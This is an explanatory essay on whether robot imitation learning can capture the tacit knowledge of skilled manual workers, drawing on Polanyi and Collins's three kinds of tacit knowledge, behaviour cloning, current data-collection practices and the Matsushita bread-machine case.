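# Can imitation learning capture the tacit knowledge of skilled manual workers?

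## Tacit knowledge and robot learning from demonstration

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but has not put, or cannot put, into words. Examples include a welder's ability to hear that the current is too high and a plasterer's ability to tell when a wall is ready for its second coat. Imitation learning, also known as learning from demonstration, uses recordings of people doing a task to adjust a robot's controller until the robot acts as they did. The two subjects developed separately, tacit knowledge in philosophy and imitation learning in factory robotics. They are connected because a worker's actions can be recorded even if the worker cannot explain them.

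### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) starts from skills in *Tacit Knowing*. A person can know how to ride a bicycle or swim without being able to tell how they keep their balance or stay afloat. Four years later, Polanyi summarized this idea in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell".

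The slogan rests on an account of attention. A carpenter planing a board feels the plane press on the palms and the handle shudder, and hears the sound of the cut rise and fall. The carpenter attends to the wood through these sensations, noticing a knot or a change of grain. In Polanyi's terms, the carpenter knows the pressures and sounds subsidiarily, as clues, and knows the wood focally. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, calls the clues the proximal term and the whole they add up to the distal term. Tacit knowing is the act that joins them. Polanyi found the same act in seeing an object and in discovering a scientific theory, so the account covers much more than handwork.

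Polanyi's account also explains why the carpenter struggles to describe the skill. People can say what they attend to, but Polanyi argues that they are uncertain about, or entirely ignorant of, the clues they rely on while attending to something else. Switching attention to a clue does not help, because the clue then loses its meaning. A carpenter who concentrates on the palm feels pressure there but no longer feels a knot. This claim is stronger than the common one that craftspeople are not good at explaining their work, but it is narrower than people often assume. It concerns only the person relying on the clue, at the time of relying on it. It does not rule out a sensor that registers the shudder in the handle, or a statistician who works out which shudders come before a change of stroke.

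In 1949 the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that nobody can define knowing how to do something in terms of knowing that certain things are true. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lays out in several versions, is a regress. Suppose that to act intelligently a person must first contemplate some proposition about how to act. Contemplating is itself something that people do well or badly, so to contemplate intelligently the person would first have to contemplate another proposition, and so on without end, and could never act. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of riding is a way for them to ride, and grasps this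 fact practically.

### From stated rules to recorded behaviour

The first serious attempts to give machines expertise relied on what experts could say. Expert systems were the main commercial form of artificial intelligence in the 1980s. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote the answers down as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, chose antibiotics using several hundred rules that its makers had worked out with physicians. If specialists cannot say what they base their judgments on, the engineer has nothing to write down. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this obstacle to automation "Polanyi's paradox".

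Robot programming by demonstration appeared in factories at about the same time, because programming robot arms line by line was tedious and expensive. In the early systems described in *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008), an operator steered the arm through the job while the computer stored the position of the gripper, the forces on the object, and the positions of the obstacles and the target. Software then divided this record into subgoals and simple moves and turned these into if-then rules, with terms such as "in contact" and "close-to".

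But the engineers had to choose a number in advance to define how close counted as "close-to". So a system could start from a real demonstration and still depend on an explicit rule where a worker would use judgement.

This symbolic approach lost momentum in the late 1980s. Researchers turned to statistical methods, including neural networks, that compare several demonstrations of one skill under slightly different conditions. These methods assume, as Billard and colleagues explain, that the essential parts of a task are those that stay the same across demonstrations. This is a good assumption, but it has exceptions. A worker may repeat a harmless habit every time, and a movement that varies may matter a great deal if the worker is adjusting it to something the sensors missed.

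### Behaviour cloning

The simplest modern method is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. It needs a dataset of N pairs, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on up to (o_N, a_N). Each o is an observation: whatever the instruments sensed at one moment, such as camera images, the angles of the robot's joints, and perhaps a force reading. Each a is the action that went with it, for example where the gripper moved next. A policy, written π, is a function from observations to next actions. Today it is usually a neural network, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside it. Given an observation, the policy assigns a probability to each action the robot might take. Training is a search for the θ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

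L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

At each recorded moment, the policy network receives the sensor readings and assigns a probability to what the demonstrator did. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is low when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions. When the robot chooses among a handful of possible moves, a moment adds about 0.1 to the sum before averaging if the policy gave the demonstrator's move 90%, and 2.3 if it gave that move 10%. For continuous movements, many engineers use a simpler loss, the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements.

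The formula doesn't require an explanation of the skill, so nobody has to name the clues that guide the carpenter's hands. If the shudder of the plane is among the observations and the carpenter's next stroke depends on it, training can find that dependence even if no one has ever noticed it. This is why the method appeals to readers of Polanyi. But the formula also doesn't measure whether the board ends up flat. A policy can predict strokes very well and still ruin the work if the few it gets wrong are the ones that matter. The formula also averages over situations that the demonstrator got into, whereas a robot's small errors may accumulate and carry it into situations that nobody demonstrated.

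The observation o contains only what the instruments sensed, which may be much less than what the worker sensed. If a carpenter slows down on hearing the cut change, but no microphone recorded the sound, the slowing looks like noise in the data. The policy can reproduce it only if something else in the record, such as a visible knot, correlates with the sound.

Much current work uses a larger variant of this set-up called a vision-language-action model. This is a neural network that takes images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs robot actions. Developers commonly start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it on demonstrations paired with instructions so that one network can attempt many tasks.

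Experimenters usually measure all these systems by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task by a criterion they have set. Robot trials are slow, and samples are often only about 20 attempts. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 has a success rate of 90%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. The success rate also depends heavily on the criterion. A robot may do well if the test is whether the parts are joined, but badly if it is whether a joiner would accept the joint.

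### Ways of recording a person at work

How much of a skill the pairs capture depends first on how engineers record it. In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm through the job by hand. The robot's joint sensors log the motion, so the robot can make every recorded movement. But the teacher's hands are on the arm, when they would normally be on the tool. A force sensor in the arm may also have trouble distinguishing the teacher's push from the push of the work.

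In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while a computer logs its sensors and movements, so observations and actions both come from the robot's own body. The work is slow. *手取り足取りでロボットに「仕事」を教える体験とは？* (2026), a report in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), follows Wei Xingfeng, who manages robot development at a factory in Zhejiang province. Wei's team was teaching a humanoid robot to lift an aluminium plate from the left, turn it, and put it in a box on the right. A person might finish such a sequence in ten-odd seconds, of which the team keeps the eight useful ones. Wei says the robot gradually begins to move on its own only after 700 repetitions of the same action and ten hours of usable data.

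Teleoperation also changes the person's movements. 宁, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *【活力中国调研行】00后“数采员”*, a China Youth Daily report, visited a training hall in Jiaxing where nearly 300 data collectors work, many with virtual-reality headsets and handheld claws. Yang Huiqin, one of the collectors, explained that demonstrators have to restrain their large movements and leave out any unsuitable small ones they make unconsciously. This may not matter for folding clothes. It is a worry for skilled trades, because tacit knowledge might well show in small movements that the worker never noticed, and the demonstrator has removed these before the recording starts.

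Handheld grippers let a person record demonstrations without a robot. The person works with a device shaped like a robot's gripper, which logs its own path. 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese technology press, lists this among the main methods now in use, along with headset-based teleoperation and first-person video. A similar robot can copy the recorded grip. But because the worker uses a pair of jaws instead of their fingers, they lose much of what they would feel and most of the ways they would hold an object. Sensor gloves preserve the hand's shape and, depending on the sensors, record how the fingers bend and how hard they press, though a robot with a different hand cannot simply replay the result.

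The least intrusive method is a head-mounted camera. *农民变身数据采集员* (滕, 2026), a Xinhua report from Shandong province, describes Hou Peifang, aged 60, who puts on an action camera each morning and folds clean laundry for ten minutes at a stretch. The system tracks her finger joints in the video, and after processing and labelling, the company feeds the result to a robot model. Such a video contains observations but no robot actions, so software has to estimate the actions from the movements of a human hand and then fit them to a machine with a different build. Even with this method, the worker must adapt to the equipment. *具身智能产业发展打开灵活就业新通道 数据采集员上岗给机器人当“老师”* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026) quotes a young part-timer who could not move his head much while wearing the camera, because doing so might void the recording.

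Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* that camera images give no direct measurement of the forces between hand, tool and material, and that the hand often hides the point of contact. Position data records the path of a movement, while force data records how hard and in which direction the person pushed. Touch sensors can detect slipping, friction and texture, but Tsuji and colleagues find that they remain mostly in research laboratories. The methods easiest to use with thousands of people therefore tend to miss what a carpenter feels through the plane.

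### Skills to hand on, and people to record

Manufacturers have a practical interest in this question. *9割超のものづくり企業が技能継承を重視* (2026), a survey by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (労働政策研究・研修機構), covers 4,342 manufacturing companies with at least 30 employees, about a fifth of those the institute wrote to in late 2025. The institute asked the companies which abilities they needed to pass on, and let them choose several.

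| Ability to hand on | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Precise, exact work | 66.3% |
| Dealing with trouble and sudden events | 65.2% |
| Ingenuity, such as adapting a working method | 59.7% |
| *Kan-kotsu*: the feel and knack for adjusting work to just the right degree | 52.6% |
| Preventing accidents | 42.1% |
| Putting the skill into words and conveying it | 33.4% |

Only 33.3% of the companies with skills to pass on considered the handover to be going well or fairly well. Among the companies where it was going badly, 62.5% blamed a lack of young workers and 50.0% a lack of time, while just 10.0% said they had failed to identify the skills they needed to pass on. The survey therefore does not support the view that tacit knowledge is the bottleneck. Many of these firms lack someone to teach, which is a reason to be interested in robots even if experienced workers could explain everything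 they know. Few companies record movement so far. Of the 943 that use digital technology to help with the handover, 57.2% have digital manuals and 2.3% use motion capture.

Companies in China are recording people on a much larger scale. Viola Zhou of Rest of World reports that two data suppliers in Guangdong were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors on the line. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of training data in two years. In September 2026 the government formally recognised "robot data collector" as a trade, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026).

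Much of this recording has little to do with skilled trades. The nearly 500 residents whom 滕 describes as trained collectors live in a community where the work is largely sweeping, cooking and laundry. Xinhua's *Chinese robots learn their craft from human mentors* (2026) describes a more relevant case, a cobbler in Hebei province who wears recording gear while repairing shoes. It also describes a data collector in Dongguan who wears a helmet camera and sensor gloves while stocking supermarket shelves. Xinhua reports that the equipment records how such workers move, what they touch and how much force they use.

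It is unclear whether hours of such material can produce a competent robot. Zhu Kai, who runs a robot training centre in Beijing, told Xinhua that Chinese firms shipped 23,000 humanoid robots within China in the first half of 2026 and that fewer than 5% were working stably on real production lines. Zhu, whose centre produces training data, attributes this to a shortage of good data. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, was less sure that more data would solve the problem. The idea that remote control and first-person video will produce robots for any environment is not crazy, Fern told Rest of World, "just very unproven".

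Volume is only part of the issue. A cobbler knows how hard to pull a thread, but also which shoes are not worth mending and what a customer will put up with. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, which people could state but do not; somatic, which resides in a trained body; and collective, which belongs to a social group. A recording might capture one kind and miss another. If engineers record skilled manual workers and train a policy to imitate them, which parts of the workers' tacit knowledge does the policy acquire, and under which conditions of recording and training? Which parts does it lack even when its movements look right?

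## Three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective

In his 1971 master's dissertation, Harry Collins described how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, and compared the process to learning a language. He recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard of Polanyi until a journal's referee told him that this was tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) separated three kinds of tacit knowledge that, by his own account, his earlier writings had mixed up.

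Collins starts from explicit knowledge, which people pass on through what he calls strings. These are patterned physical things, such as a printed page, a spoken sentence or a circuit diagram. Knowledge is tacit when people have not passed it on through strings or cannot do so. The reason may be how people deal with one another (relational), the nature of human bodies and brains (somatic), or how societies work (collective). Collins calls these weak, medium and strong tacit knowledge, according to how hard each is to make explicit.

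### Relational knowledge: the TEA laser

Collins describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or a teacher may not realise what the learner lacks and so never mention it, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a post on the practitioner blog Commoncog, adds that explaining the knowledge may take too long or that the people who have it may be bad at teaching. Somebody can make any one piece of relational knowledge explicit by asking the right question and getting an honest answer, but nobody could make all of it explicit at once, because there is always something nobody has noticed yet.

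The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser produces powerful pulses of light from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories, located in the summer of 1971, that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days. Success was also clear, since a laser either works or it doesn't.

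Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins mapped twelve such transfers of information, and in four of them a person had moved to another laboratory for a time. Go-betweens did not help, and physicists twice told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

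Part of the trouble was competition, because physicists who feared for their grants would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. In other cases the people with working lasers did not know why the lasers worked. In *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, a Physics Today interview, Collins gives the example of a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electrical charge. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be. Physicists working from the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance, which opposes sudden changes of current, was too high for the laser to work. Physicists who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do.

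Builders could also be too careful. One source laboratory described the curve of its electrodes with equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Collins reports that another had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, "both with complete success". He estimates that a little cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

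The short lead is an encouraging example for anyone who wants to train robots by imitation, because copying passed on something vital that nobody had identified. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubts that it was knowledge. The leads were short because physicists copied existing designs, and nobody was responding to their length, so it is hard to say who had the knowledge. This matters in practice because a builder who only copies will reproduce the short lead and the needlessly perfect electrodes with equal care, and will not know which to give up when the bench is too small.

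Seven laboratories in a new field are a small sample, and Collins accepted that somebody might one day build the laser from papers alone, but a later case supports the same conclusion. Russian physicists had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, and Western laboratories could not repeat the measurement for about 20 years. They succeeded in summer 1999, after a member of the Russian group spent time in a Glasgow laboratory. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

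### Somatic knowledge: balancing a bicycle

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits and make-up of the human body, including the brain. Collins takes over Polanyi's example of the bicycle, for which Polanyi also supplied the physics. Suppose that a cyclist moving at speed v starts to tip sideways and is now at an angle α from the vertical. Steering towards that side puts the bicycle on a curve, and the turn tends to tip the rider back up, much as a cornering bus throws its passengers outward. The two effects balance when the curve has the radius

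r = v² / (g tan α)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles tan α is almost the same as α, which gives Polanyi's rule that the radius should be proportional to v²/α. At 5 metres per second and an angle of 5 degrees, the cyclist needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is only about 7 metres, so a slow cyclist has to steer much more sharply.

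Nobody rides a bicycle by working out this formula, because the angle changes before the calculation is finished. Collins attributes this to the speed of human reactions. He points out that a bicycle would topple more slowly on the Moon, so a rider there might have time to follow instructions. A machine with quick enough reactions could use the formula on Earth. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Philosophia Scientiæ's call for papers for a special issue on Collins's work, notes that robots already ride bicycles. For Collins, both the formula and the working robot make the knowledge explicit, though some critics reject this use of the word. Neither is much help to a child learning to ride, who still has to practise.

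### Collective knowledge: riding in traffic

A cyclist who can balance still has to get across a busy junction. Collins, quoted by Commoncog, describes making eye contact with drivers in just the right way to cross safely without provoking an unwanted response. How to do this differs between Amsterdam, Delhi and Beijing. Collins wrote in 2010 that people in China cycle at night without lights in ways that would seem suicidal in the West.

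Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it because they take part in that society's life. It stays tacit because the right behaviour depends on the situation, and nobody knows how to list the situations in advance or say how a convention will apply to the next one. Collins calls such actions polimorphic, in contrast to mimeomorphic actions, which a person can reproduce by repeating the same behaviour. He illustrates the difference with a *Star Trek* episode in which the android Data watches a dance once, repeats it faultlessly and then improvises equally well. Collins accepts the repetition but objects to the improvisation, because whether a new step looks inventive or foolish depends on fashion, the partner and the place.

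Collins says that nothing will make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He means that we can't get there by small steps from present science, though he allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow. In the meantime, he treats the social as Newton treated gravity, as something with obvious effects and an unknown mechanism. He expects machines to fall short in collective knowledge, a claim that can now be tested against the record of driverless cars.

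The sociologist Stephen Turner denies that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that social interaction can explain everything Collins uses it to explain. Two cyclists from the same city may have formed separate habits that fit together because years of near misses have adjusted them, not because the cyclists draw on a common store of knowledge. The two views differ on what a machine would need, since Collins thinks it would have to join a society, while on Turner's view enough interaction and correction might be sufficient.

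### A plasterer finishing a wall

Collins's account of a master baker's work offers a model for dividing up a manual job. He says a machine can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far the finished loaf may depart from the ideal, because that judgement takes collective tacit knowledge. The work of a plasterer putting the final coat on a wall can be divided in the same way.

| Part of the job | Kind, on Collins's scheme | What could make it explicit |
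|---|---|---|
| Washing out the bucket, because bits of old plaster make the next mix set faster | Relational | Somebody mentions it |
| Telling by touch when the coat is firm enough to trowel | Somatic, or partly relational | A question to the plasterer, or a measurement of firmness |
| Changing the trowel's angle and pressure as the plaster stiffens | Somatic | Force measurements and a model of the stroke, or a machine that does it |
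| Deciding that the wall is good enough for this room and this client | Collective | Nothing at present |

The second row is hard to classify. If an apprentice asks when the wall is ready, the plasterer may say that it is ready when plaster no longer comes off on a fingertip. That part of the knowledge seems relational, because the apprentice only had to ask. The answer leaves out how hard to press and how much plaster on the finger is too much, which the plasterer may be unable to explain. A manufacturer could replace part of the judgement with a table of setting times for different temperatures, but the plasterer would still need to touch a wall that dries unevenly.

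Zwart (2013) argues in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge* that such muddles arise because the relational category rests on a different principle from the other two. Relational knowledge is defined by why nobody has stated it, whereas somatic and collective knowledge are defined by where they reside. The same piece of know-how, such as the touch test, can therefore fit both kinds of definition. Zwart also suggests that knowledge can move between categories, and recommends saying for whom it is tacit, and when. The knowledge behind the clean bucket, for example, is tacit for the new apprentice but explicit for the plaster company's chemist.

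The last row is also open to some doubt. A contract may set a tolerance, such as a gap of no more than 3 millimetres under a long straightedge, which a machine can check. But ripples within the tolerance will show badly in a hallway where light falls along the wall, and the owner of an old cottage may dislike a wall that is too flat. The written standard replaces part of the plasterer's judgement, but the plasterer still has to decide when it is irrelevant.

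Stephen Henry, a physician, describes trying the scheme in the Polanyi Society's journal, *Tradition and Discovery*. He filmed doctors and patients during ordinary appointments, then interviewed them using the film as a prompt. Most of their comments concerned relational knowledge, in this case things they hadn't noticed at the time. Patients rarely mentioned the doctor's tone of voice, which Henry thinks Collins might class as somatic. One patient called her doctor much kinder than the previous one, a judgement that takes collective knowledge of what counts as kindness in a doctor. These results show that people can use the categories, but not how much of each kind of knowledge the work contains, because interviews bring out only what people can put into words.

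Even the laser example can be classified in more than one way. Collins now says that a lot of the builders' tacit knowledge was relational, while Taber's (2013) review of the book treats the craft knowledge that laboratories struggle to pass to one another as collective. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) points out that the ambiguity between tacit and explicit knowledge has strategic uses in labour conflicts. For example, a plasterer negotiating over pay has a motive to say that a skill can't be explained, which an employer who hopes to record it has a motive to deny.

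### Rival accounts of skill

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence, thought the body was central to skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of skill. In driving, a novice changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a plan, such as getting there quickly, and takes responsibility for it. On a wet bend, a proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast and then decides whether to brake, while an expert's foot has already come off the accelerator. The brothers argued that the expert no longer follows the novice's rules, even quickly and unconsciously, but responds as the body has learned to respond in similar situations.

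Collins agrees that experts don't consult rules. Skilled typists slow down if they think about where the keys are, but he takes this to be a fact about typists, since a machine could type from a rule at any speed. His main objection is that Dreyfus groups two different things together as expertise. Taking a bend depends on the senses and muscles, while guessing whether the driver at a junction will give way depends on social understanding, and a driver could be very good at one and hopeless at the other. Dreyfus could answer that drivers don't feel any difference between the two. Collins accepts that the two kinds feel alike to the person who has them, which he thinks is probably why nobody distinguished them sooner.

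The philosopher Charles Lowney, a follower of Polanyi, goes further in the same issue of *Tradition and Discovery*, arguing that all three kinds share Polanyi's structure of clues and whole. Lowney thinks Collins makes bodily skill look mechanical by choosing examples such as copy typing and a sieve that sorts stones. It looks less mechanical when a fighter meets a blow that nobody has thrown before with a fitting response that is also new. Lowney suspects there may be no clean answer to whether the body or the musical culture settles which chord is right for a jazz pianist to play next. He also suspects that judgement and invention run through the whole of a craft, including the handwork.

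Studies of how apprentices learn also cast doubt on the division. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn a trade by doing small but real parts of its work and gradually taking on more. Lave had studied tailors in Liberia, whose apprentices began with finishing work, such as hems and buttons, and learned to cut cloth only later. Mistakes in a hem do little damage, and by the time apprentices came to cutting they had handled many finished garments. Lave and Wenger also discussed American supermarkets where apprentice butchers learned little about cutting meat because they worked at the wrapping machine, where they couldn't see the cutters.

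In *Fire Craft*, O'Connor (2025), a sociologist, describes learning glassblowing in a New York studio where people work in small teams, and calls the result writing "not about glassblowing but from glassblowing". One person in such a team might turn and shape the glass while another blows down the pipe or fetches more from the furnace, and the glass is cooling all the time. A learner has to pick up the feel of the material and the habits of the other people together, with no chance to practise them separately. This is one reason O'Connor includes the fellow glassblowers and their social world in the account. It is still the story of one learner, whose skills are modest by O'Connor's own description.

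Collins answered his critics in *Tradition and Discovery*. He says Lowney had taken him to be sorting occupations, with the master craftsman under one kind of tacit knowledge and the fighter under another, when he had stressed throughout the book that the three kinds usually occur together. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but this would be wrong by a collective standard of what counts as a right move. The bodily response may still be somatic. Collins also concedes that he has not found a way to reconcile his wish to treat knowledge as a kind of stuff, apart from human experience, with his view that only humans know anything.

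Collins's reply addresses the charge that he misclassified craftsmen, but doesn't resolve the example of the jazz pianist's chord. If a single act contains several kinds of knowledge, one way to tell them apart is to see whether a person can lose one and keep another. A plasterer who moves abroad still knows how to use a trowel but has to learn what clients there will accept. A retired plasterer with arthritic hands can no longer skim a wall but can still see when someone else's work isn't good enough. Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk and judge as practitioners do without being able to do the work. These cases suggest that people who already have both somatic and collective knowledge can lose one and keep the other. They don't show that anyone could have learned to judge walls without years of plastering, or without the company of other plasterers. The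 apprenticeship studies therefore don't refute Collins's categories, but they raise doubt about whether a learner, human or machine, can acquire each kind of knowledge separately.

### What the theories predict about recordings

None of these writers tried to predict the results of training robots on recordings, so the predictions below are extrapolations. Collins's classification gives the most definite ones. Recordings should capture more relational knowledge than manuals do, because the washed bucket appears on film whether or not the plasterer thinks it worth mentioning. They will miss whatever happens off camera and whatever a worker chooses to conceal. A robot may also copy harmless habits along with the vital ones. Collins sees no barrier in principle to machines acquiring somatic knowledge. The difficulties should come from limited sensors, motors and data, and should shrink as these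 improve.

Collins expects collective knowledge to be the main obstacle for machines. In a 2016 presentation he said computers would be unable to mimic human performance until they could be embedded in social life. If so, a plastering robot will do well in houses like those it was trained on but fail when the same wall needs a different finish, and more recordings of the same kind will not fix this. Collins has since partly softened his position. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes "startling improvements" in how neural networks handle language and says they have the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, though he still finds that they lack a moral compass. A machine that keeps up in this way learns from the traces of social life without taking much part in it, which is closer to learning from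 recordings than his earlier position seemed to allow.

Dreyfus would have found a policy trained on examples more promising than an expert system, because it doesn't depend on explicit rules, which experts don't use. In the 1990s he wrote that neural networks might learn from experience without rules, but that to generalise as people do they would need something like a human body and human needs. This suggests that a robot will cope with situations similar to the recorded ones but make strange errors in less similar ones, and that practising with its own body will help it more than further films of somebody else. On this view, differences between the robot's hand and the worker's ought to matter a great deal, whereas Collins considers them only an engineering problem.

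Lowney's position implies that robots will also fail at purely physical work when a material behaves in a new way and a craftsman would improvise. It would be undermined if robots came to handle unfamiliar materials as resourcefully as craftsmen do and failed only at judging what clients want. Repeated failures with unfamiliar materials would not refute Collins, because he claims only that a machine could have somatic knowledge in principle. His claim about collective knowledge is more open to refutation. Lowney notes that Collins himself calls it a "hostage to fortune" and says that evidence could prove it false.

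The apprenticeship studies suggest that engineers may be recording the wrong thing. Most demonstrations show a capable person doing a whole task smoothly, but an apprentice also sees botched work, other people's corrections and the simple jobs that come before the hard ones. If Lave and Wenger are right about how people learn, and the same holds for machines, an hour of mistakes being corrected should teach a robot more than another hour of faultless plastering. A camera on one glassblower's head would also miss much of what their partner does.

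Turner and Collins would disagree about how a robot could adapt to a new town where people like their walls rougher. On Turner's account, recording the complaints of a few dozen clients and training the robot on them could be enough to correct its work. Collins would expect the retrained robot to finish those clients' walls correctly but misjudge the next unusual house, until people in the town dealt with it as they deal with one another.

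## Actions that can be copied and actions that depend on social context

A plasterer has to match the finish to local taste, while a mechanic can tighten wheel nuts the same way for every customer. In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch (1999) use this difference to explain which human actions machines can take over.

They call an action mimeomorphic if people try to do it the same way whenever the situation is the same, or are satisfied with doing so. Swinging a golf club is one of their examples. No golfer repeats a swing exactly, so "the same" means within some tolerance. An action is polimorphic if people in a community expect it to vary with the social context, as they do with a love letter. Copying out a successful love letter and sending it to a different person would reproduce the behaviour but probably not the success. DevelopSense, a blog on software testing, explains that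 "mimeo" comes from the mimeograph, an old stencil duplicator, and that "poli" is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city".

The distinction depends on whether repeating the same movement is enough, not on how hard the movement is. A golf swing takes years to learn, but golfers want to repeat a good swing, so a machine that reproduces the movement has done what they were trying to do. A small child can say hello, but a cheerful hello that suits a colleague in the corridor is wrong at a funeral, and a little strange the fourth time in one morning. Collins, de Vries and Bijker (1997) point out in *Ways of going on* that some mimeomorphic actions (those that can be reproduced by copying the movement) are too complex to mechanise. They warn against confusing these with actions that people can master only through socialisation, which means learning by living among those who already do them.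 Better motors and sensors might solve the problem of complexity, but they would not give a robot the social understanding that a greeting requires.

Because the definition depends on what people are trying to do, similar movements can be classified differently. Soldiers drill until they all salute in the same way, so a salute is a mimeomorphic greeting, whereas a nod to a neighbour is not. Mimeomorphic actions can also include physical adjustments. A golfer stands differently on a slope, and a plasterer changes the pressure on the trowel as the coat stiffens, but neither needs to know anything about society to do so. A robot could therefore vary its movements a great deal and still perform only mimeomorphic actions.

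Collins argues that copying visible behaviour is unlikely to reproduce an action unless the action is mimeomorphic. He mentions a machine that records a trainer's movements and replays them to spray chairs with paint. Even if the trainer is highly skilled and cannot explain the skill, playback will work as long as the factory wants every chair sprayed the same way.

### The bread machine and the master baker

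The best-known dispute about building a craftsman's knowledge into a machine concerns the home bread machine that the Japanese firm Matsushita Electric developed in the 1980s. *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), by the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, describes its development. Early versions made poor bread, and the developers couldn't work out why. According to *La máquina de hacer pan* (Mondaca, 2023), the software developer Ikuko Tanaka proposed learning from the most renowned baker in Osaka, who worked at the Osaka International Hotel.

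The baker could not tell the team what they needed to know, so Tanaka became his apprentice. She noticed that he was twisting the dough as well as stretching it, and described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". After a year of trial and error, they had a design that, in Nonaka and Takeuchi's account, reproduced his technique. The machine sold well, and other companies made their own. *Bread Machines*, a 1993 article in the Christian Science Monitor, predicted that close to 4 million American households would have one by the end of that year.

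Nonaka and Takeuchi used the story to support a general theory of how companies create knowledge. Tanaka first picked up the baker's tacit knowledge by working beside him (socialisation). She then put it into words (externalisation), and the engineers joined it to other explicit knowledge in a product and its manual (combination). Finally, people practise what they have read or heard until it becomes tacit again (internalisation). If this is right, a craftsman's tacit knowledge is mostly knowledge that nobody has put into words yet, and an observant apprentice who describes it well can help engineers build it into a machine.

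### What the machine took over

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. The following table is based on an adapted version of their breakdown that Collins later published.

| Action | Master baker | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the place of work | Polimorphic | A person does it; polimorphic |
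| Choosing the recipe, size and crust colour | Polimorphic | A person does it, from a limited range; polimorphic |
| Dealing with varying ingredients and brands | Polimorphic | A person does it; polimorphic |
| Choosing how much the loaf may vary | Polimorphic | The designers do it; polimorphic |
| Picking up the ingredients | Mimeomorphic | A person does it; mimeomorphic |
| Measuring | Polimorphic | A person does it; mimeomorphic |
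| Setting the program and the dough size | Not needed | A person does it; mimeomorphic |
| Mixing and kneading | Mimeomorphic | The machine mimics it |
| Shaping | Mimeomorphic | The machine mimics it |
| Baking | Mimeomorphic | The machine mimics it |

The machine took over three of the baker's nine actions, and all three were mimeomorphic. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the skill the machine took over, since the work could be divided into actions differently and kneading is a large part of the labour. The table is more useful for showing who performs the other six actions.

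Measuring is the only action that changed type. A baker judges quantities by eye and adds a little more or less salt to get the taste they want. The user of a machine fills a cup and levels it off, and the manufacturer tries to make this as foolproof as possible. Panasonic's *Automatic Breadmaker Operating Instructions and Recipes*, for a later model from the same company, since renamed, lists a measuring cup and spoon among the accessories. It allows 400 to 550 grams of strong flour and 0.75 to 8 grams of yeast for a loaf.

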